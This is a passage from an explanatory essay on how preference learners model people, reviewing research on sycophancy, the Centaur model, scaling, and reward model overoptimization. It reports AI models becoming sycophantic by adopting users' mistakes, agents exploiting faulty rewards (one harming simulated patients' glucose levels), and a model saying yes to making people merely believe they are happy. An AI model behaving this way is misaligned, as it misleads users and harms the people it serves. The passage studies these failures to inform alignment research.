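Personalization can even make an assistant more likely to disagree with the user. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, compared answers from nine models with and without a description of the user. When users asked for personal advice, the personalized answer was more emotionally supportive in 66% of pairs but more accepting of the user's framing of the problem in only 27%. Personalized answers tended to use details about the user to suggest another way of seeing the problem. On factual questions, personalization did not systematically increase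 sycophancy.

In debates, the personalized answer was more open to the user's position in 70% of pairs. Kelley and Riedl also ran ten-round debates with one model, which became more likely to abandon its position as the debate went on. A description of its opponent did not significantly increase that likelihood, but an opponent who appealed to personal experience did.

Withholding memories to reduce sycophancy can also deprive an assistant of helpful ones. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on cases chosen because they tended to cause failures, and counted a case as a failure if any of three answers was sycophantic. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rate, 59%, but it failed to make full use of helpful memories in 23% of a separate set of cases. Claude Opus 4.5 failed to make full use of them in only 2% of that set, but its sycophancy failure rate was 87.5%.

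A strict filter that passed on only memories similar to the user's question reduced average sycophancy failures from 88% to 14%, but failures to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%. Pulipaka and colleagues found a better balance by instructing the model to judge whether each memory was relevant and never to treat the user's beliefs as fact.

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and block launches over behavior problems even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction, which would change the link, and to add more personalization features. Some newer models have since resisted sycophancy well in particular tests, such as GPT 5.1 with the students' profiles and Claude 4.6 Opus with the invented ones. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the user's mistake on 40.2% of Bensal and colleagues' moral questions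 when it had notes from a memory system, compared with 1.6% when it had the full conversation instead.

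## Whether larger human models make the errors worse

A preference learner can grow in three ways. Its human model can become larger and more accurate, the learner can hold more data on each person, and its optimizer (the part that searches for high-scoring actions) can become stronger. All three count as scaling, but their effects can differ when the link is wrong.

In the earlier calculation for direct scoring, searching more options and removing noise from the predictor both magnified the average result, whether it was good or bad for the person. More data on a person can instead make the picks worse even as it makes the forecasts perfect, as in the example of liking and compulsion. This can happen when only the person's own history shows what they can't stop watching.

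For a system whose link and optimizer stay the same, there are three hypotheses about what a more accurate human model does:

| Hypothesis | As forecasts improve, people end up | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling amplifies the error | Worse off | A feed that finds exactly how moreish it can get before users quit |
| Scaling shrinks the error | Better off | A reward model that stops overrating invented citations |
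| Scaling leaves the error alone | About the same | A model that forecasts the late-night viewer perfectly but can't tell enjoyment from compulsion |

### Centaur

The best-known large human model is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) describe in *Centaur: a foundation model of human cognition*. They started with Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, and trained it further on written transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people made over 10 million choices. The only training objective was to predict the participants' responses.

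In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025), Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on participants left out of its training data. The geometric mean of the probabilities it assigned to their actual choices was 64%, compared with 57% for specialized psychological models and 56% for the original Llama. Centaur also predicted choices well in modified experiments. When a gambling task had three options instead of two, its figure was 66%, compared with 38% for the specialized model.

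Critics accept that Centaur forecasts well but doubt that it captures why people choose as they do. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took four tasks that Centaur predicts especially well and replaced the instructions with an order to always choose the letter J. A model that followed the instructions would have predicted J every time. Centaur still predicted the original participants' choices, and did so more accurately than the specialized models on all four tasks. On two, it beat them even when given only the sequence of earlier choices. Liu and Ding suggest that it relies partly on patterns such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their responses. It also uses the instructions to some extent, since it predicted best when given the real ones.

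Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) show in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* how such patterns can mislead. A player chooses between two slot machines. One pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds swap after fifty rounds. If the player rarely changes machines, the rule "same as last time" predicts almost every choice. But a simulated player that follows this rule may never respond to the swap.

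They then let Centaur play by itself, so it saw its own earlier choices instead of a person's. Centaur had predicted the choices of simulated learners better than Llama did, but it adapted less to the swap, and in some runs it never changed machines. In another task, people explore more when they have more rounds left. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur explored about as much as people do, but Namazova and colleagues found that it did not explore more when it had more rounds left.

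A preference learner needs more than a forecast of the next choice, because its own actions put people in situations that their records don't cover. The forecast "same as last time" resembles the model in which someone enjoys 99 boring days of work. Both are right on most days but contain nothing about what the person is trying to achieve.

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur could fit almost any data with regular patterns, whether or not a human mind produced them, and so models behavior but not cognition. *Centaur: A model without a theory* adds that predicting behavior successfully does not mean explaining it. Namazova and colleagues point out that a simulator can be useful without explaining anything, as long as it behaves realistically. Centaur does not always behave realistically. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), it performed near chance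 and no better than comparable Llama models.

### Simulating individual people

Other projects try to simulate particular people. *AI Awareness* (2025) describes one that interviewed over 1,000 people and built a simulation of each. The simulations predicted the participants' survey answers with 85% fidelity. This is good evidence that richer data on a person improves forecasts. But answering a survey is also behavior, so a system that acts on the answers still needs a model of how those answers relate to the person's values.

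In *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (2026), people's own explanations helped predict their reactions to product ideas, while explanations from a language model often made the predictions worse. One respondent doubted that plant-based ingredients would protect well enough. A simulated respondent might instead favor the product for its natural ingredients because the description presented them as a benefit, and a system that relied on such reasons would mistake the seller's claims for the customer's values.

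### Do language models expect people to be rational?

A general-purpose language model also contains assumptions about how people behave. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 9,831 choices between gambles, such as a certain $5 or a 50% chance of $10. The researchers asked each model to reason step by step and predict what a person would choose. They compared the predictions with people's real choices and with the choice that has the higher expected value (average payout).

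| Model | Correlation with people's choices | Correlation with the higher expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.94 |

People's choices correlated at only 0.48 with the higher expected value, so every model overestimated how rational people are. The larger Llama model predicted people better than the smaller one but also exaggerated their rationality more. From Llama 3 70B to GPT-4o, the exaggeration grew while the correlation between predictions and real choices hardly changed. GPT-4o's predictions were closer to human choices when Liu and colleagues asked it to predict monkeys' choices instead of people's.

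They also tested how the models infer preferences by asking them to rank 47 choices between groups of candies by how strongly each choice showed a liking for a particular candy. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with that of a standard rational model, compared with 0.62 for Llama 3 8B. Its correlation with people's ranking was even higher, at 0.97, because people also tend to assume that others choose rationally.

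The test had no true preferences to compare with, so it doesn't show that the stronger models inferred preferences correctly. If a person's choices are biased, a model and a human judge can agree on a wrong inference, and developers who use human judges to check a model's inferences could miss the error.

Later studies mostly examine the choices that models make themselves, which may differ from the choices they expect people to make. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) reports that leading reasoning models come close to maximizing expected value when they choose between gambles. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) also found that reasoning makes models' choices more rational. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) report that larger or more advanced models respond more like humans on preference tasks but often more rationally on belief tasks. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) warns that agreement between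 models' and people's choices does not alone show that the same process produced them.

### What improves with scale

In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) measured how forecasts of people change as models grow. They compared 85 language models of the same design, trained with 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. More training computation steadily improved forecasts of survey answers, choices in the Centaur experiments and changes in people's lives over time.

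They also tested 35 public models with up to 70 billion parameters. For at least a third of the psychology experiments, they do not expect scale alone to bring much improvement. These include experiments on risk aversion and on how people apply what they learned in one task to a related one. Further training on human choices did not solve this. On four of the five experiments that improved least with scale, models with 7 or 8 billion parameters did not do significantly better than much smaller ones. The exception was an experiment involving differences in how steeply people discount the future, which is encouraging for cases like Alice's.

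A larger model may therefore get better at predicting behavior on average without getting better at predicting some of people's biases. A preference learner needs to recognize those biases to separate mistakes from preferences. However, Ziems and colleagues tested models that had not been trained as assistants, and they caution that their results may not hold for frontier reasoning models.

### Larger reward models and stronger optimizers

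In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton varied the size of the human model separately from the strength of the optimizer. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as the true reward. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its judgments and optimized the same language model against each one.

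As optimization became stronger, the true reward first rose and then fell. For best-of-N sampling, it followed

true reward = d · (α − β · d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized and original language models. α describes the initial gain and β how quickly overoptimization reduces it. The reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β).

Larger reward models had a smaller β. For example, suppose α = 1 and a larger reward model lowers β from 0.25 to 0.2. The highest true reward then rises from 1 to 1.25, and the peak comes when the system picks from about 1,400 answers instead of 150. More training data also helped. There was weak evidence that reward models with equally good forecasts held up equally well, whatever their size.

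This supports the hypothesis that scaling shrinks errors, but only errors in predicting the judge. The judge's labels matched the true reward by design, and Gao and colleagues say their experiment's main omission is the gap between labels and what people want. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. It found that smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

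When the reward itself is wrong, a more capable optimizer can make results worse. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested agents on nine faulty reward functions across four simulated environments, varying the agents' size, training time, available actions and accuracy of observation. More capable agents often earned more of the faulty reward and less of the true one. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of these it dropped suddenly once the agents passed some level of ability.

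Optimizing a faulty reward can cause harm even when that reward is positively correlated with the true one. In every environment in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), the two rewards were correlated as long as the agents behaved normally. One agent controlled insulin doses and was rewarded partly for saving money on insulin. Strongly optimizing that reward left patients' glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

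Both of these studies show that a stronger optimizer can make a wrong link more harmful, but neither varied the accuracy of a human model, so they don't show whether a better forecast has the same effect.

### Sycophancy by model size

If larger models predict better what users want to hear, we might expect them to be more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recall early evidence for this from Perez and colleagues, who found that larger language models more often repeated a user's preferred answer. Later results point in both directions:

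| Study | Models | Result for larger or newer models |
|---|---|---|
| *How Scaling VLMs Trades Cognitive Biases* | Models that read images and text | Mostly more sycophantic |
| *SycoPhantasy* | Small open models that read images and text | Much less sycophantic |
| *Perturbation Probing* | Five Qwen models | More resistant to sycophancy |
| *SyPS* | Models with up to 70 billion parameters | No consistent effect of size |
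| *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* | 102 models from 17 companies | No trend by release date |

*SycoPhantasy* (2026) found a correlation of −0.96 between model size and sycophancy, but the reported significance level implies that it tested only six models. *How Scaling VLMs Trades Cognitive Biases* (2025) notes that trick questions may simply have confused its larger models.

Training seems to matter at least as much as size. In *Perturbation Probing* (2026), resistance rose from 2.6 for a 2-billion-parameter model to 19.3 for a 14-billion-parameter one, but two 4-billion-parameter models from different generations scored 13.1 and 6.4. *SyPS* (2026) also found large differences between models of similar size, although its largest model was the least sensitive to social cues. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) counted the considerations in each model's advice that supported or opposed what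 the user was already inclined to do.

Greater ability can make a model more or less sycophantic. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) gave models hard math problems with wrong hints. GPT-5.1 followed the hint in 8 of 100 cases, while the much weaker GPT-3.5 never did. According to the paper, a model has to be fairly capable to construct a plausible argument for a wrong answer. But on easier problems, GPT-3.5 was sycophantic 24–32% of the time. A more capable chat model may know better what the user wants to hear, but it also knows better what is true, so we can't predict from its size alone which effect will be stronger.

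### Could a larger model repair the link?

Larger models might reduce these errors because they learn from much more than clicks. Their training text includes people's plans, regrets, arguments and advice to friends. A model that represents what people believe, where they go wrong and what they would endorse on reflection could get better at inferring values from behavior, as well as at predicting behavior. Several earlier results support this. For example, a learner that modeled what raters could see usually stopped rewarding hidden errors, and knowing the type of someone's bias was often enough to infer their values well.

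In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) recalls worrying around 2015 that a robot told to clean a room would knock down a carefully built house of cards, because it would have no information that anyone valued it. Today's language models can predict that the person probably wants to keep the house of cards. But developers don't train systems to pursue what a language model predicts people want. They fit a separate reward model to flawed human feedback.

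Training on behavior rewards a model for learning about people's values, but often only weakly. Suppose that two models both give the late-night viewer a 73% chance of watching another video. One also represents the viewer's regret, which helps only with the 1% of records that show whether people delete the app. For those records, it correctly forecasts a 60% chance of deletion, while the other model forecasts 50%. Its average log score is better by only 0.0002, or about 0.03% of the total loss, which an engineer would not notice on a small test set.

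With a million records, the advantage adds up to about 200 units of log-likelihood, which is overwhelming evidence. A large model with enough data could therefore learn about regret, but the feed would still queue another video until someone added regret to the link. If opposite accounts of a person's values predict the same behavior in every situation, no amount of such data can show which one is right.

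The developer could ask the model what people want and use the answer as the goal. Dragan calls this promising but not yet reliable. Dragan asked a model whether it would make people believe they were happy if improving their lives was too hard. The model answered no when prompted for a yes or no with an explanation, but yes when prompted for only a yes or no. A strong optimizer could exploit inconsistencies like this.

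Dragan also recommends that systems stay uncertain about the reward function. That would help when the data don't show whether people like a feature or only something that usually comes with it, but not when feedback is systematically biased, because more of it would make the system more confident in the wrong answer.

### The deciding experiment

A clean test would keep the link and the optimizer fixed and vary only the human model's accuracy. For example, a video platform could rank the same pool of videos by predicted viewing time for everyone, but randomly assign people to predictors of different accuracy. It would measure each predictor's accuracy on new behavior, ask people the next day whether their time was well spent, and later check who had stopped visiting.

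The platform would need at least three levels of accuracy, because better prediction can help at first and then do harm. It should also run every predictor with a second link, such as predicted satisfaction. If higher accuracy does harm under the first link but helps under the second, the link is the cause. If answers on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.8, detecting a difference of 0.1 points with 80% probability would take about 5,000 people per group, which is a small number for a large platform.

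This design suits direct scoring. Under inversion, the link is part of the human model, so researchers would have to keep the link fixed and improve only the rest of the model, such as its forecast of how fast people walk regardless of their goal.

Several experiments contain parts of this design:

| Experiment | What varied | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* | Size and training data of the reward model | A link that could be wrong |
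| Aridor and colleagues (Netflix) | Quality of the recommender | People's own judgments of the result |
| Khambatta and colleagues (news articles) | What the system predicts | Several levels of accuracy |
| Shah and colleagues (learned biases) | The network's starting point | Real people and a fixed link |

Perhaps no one has run the complete experiment, though Netflix's tests come close. Language model developers could train reward models of several sizes on the same thumbs-up ratings, use each to train a copy of the same assistant, and have independent experts judge whether each copy's advice helped.
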